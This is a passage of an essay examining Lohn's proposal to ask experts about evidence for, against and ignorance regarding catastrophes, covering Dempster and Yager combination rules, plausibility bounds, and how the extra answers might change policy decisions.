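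Lohn shows that the two groups of experts could even have the same belief. If the sceptics' numbers (C, N, I) were (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's were (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), they would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. These numbers are hypothetical because nobody asked the experts for them. They also rely on Lohn's formula for probability, C / (C + N), which assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the known evidence. With so much ignorance, the probability depends largely on that assumption. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead give the sceptics a probability of about 0.25 and the concerned group about 0.50.

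In the die example, belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on the probability. Lohn warns that this isn't always so, especially when analysts combine conflicting evidence. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. Their combined confidence depends on what the other 85 and 80 percent mean, and on the rule for combining the two judgments. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest. Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, is for experts who have reviewed the same evidence.

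| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
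| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the combined figure is well below both experts' estimates, so it can't be a bound on what either of them thinks. It is correct only if each expert has independent evidence and the analyst began at even odds. If the experts read the same reports, the rule counts those reports twice. The answers to the extra questions would show whether an expert's remainder means ignorance or evidence against. That distinction makes more difference in this table than the choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules.

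### Would the extra questions improve decisions?

Lohn reports no experiment on whether the new numbers lead to better decisions, and says that the main aim is to understand and communicate risk, not to measure it more accurately. To see how the numbers might change a decision, suppose a government can pay 1 for a precaution that prevents a catastrophe costing 10. It should buy the precaution if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1.

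An expert who gives a probability of 0.25 would advise buying the precaution. If the full answer is (0.25, 0.75, 0), belief and plausibility are both 0.25 and the advice is the same. If it is (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997. With these figures as bounds, maximin favours buying, while E-admissibility permits either choice. The sceptics' hypothetical answer changes the advice more. Their probability of 0.001 is a reason not to buy, but their plausibility is 0.5005, so maximin favours buying. It also favours buying protection against any other hazard of the same size that experts know little about. If the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, high plausibilities of catastrophe both with and without it would give the government little guidance.

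Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies. This could correct a habit of ignoring poorly understood dangers, but a minister who hears "0.997" may mistake it for a probability. A plausibility close to 1 may simply mean that there is little evidence against something.

The benefit is clearer if the government can pay 0.2 for a study before it decides. Suppose the expert's 0.25 reflects ignorance that the study would remove. The government could then buy the precaution only if it is needed, at an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45, instead of paying 1 at once. If the 0.25 instead reflects known odds, like those of a die, the study would reveal nothing and waste 0.2. Asking how much of an estimate rests on ignorance can therefore change the right choice from acting now to investigating first. A Bayesian could get the same benefit by asking experts how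 far they expect their probabilities to move after the study, so the example supports asking about evidence more than using belief functions.

The new answers will also be hard to check. Experts have had more practice with probabilities, as Lohn notes, and no strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest ranges. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored at all. But researchers could test the questions on events that will be settled within a year. They could give some decision-makers only experts' probabilities, give others the two extra answers as well, and compare the outcomes of their choices. A third group could receive the probabilities and experts' estimates of how much they might change. If that group did as well as the second, policymakers could get the same benefit without adopting a new theory of uncertainty.
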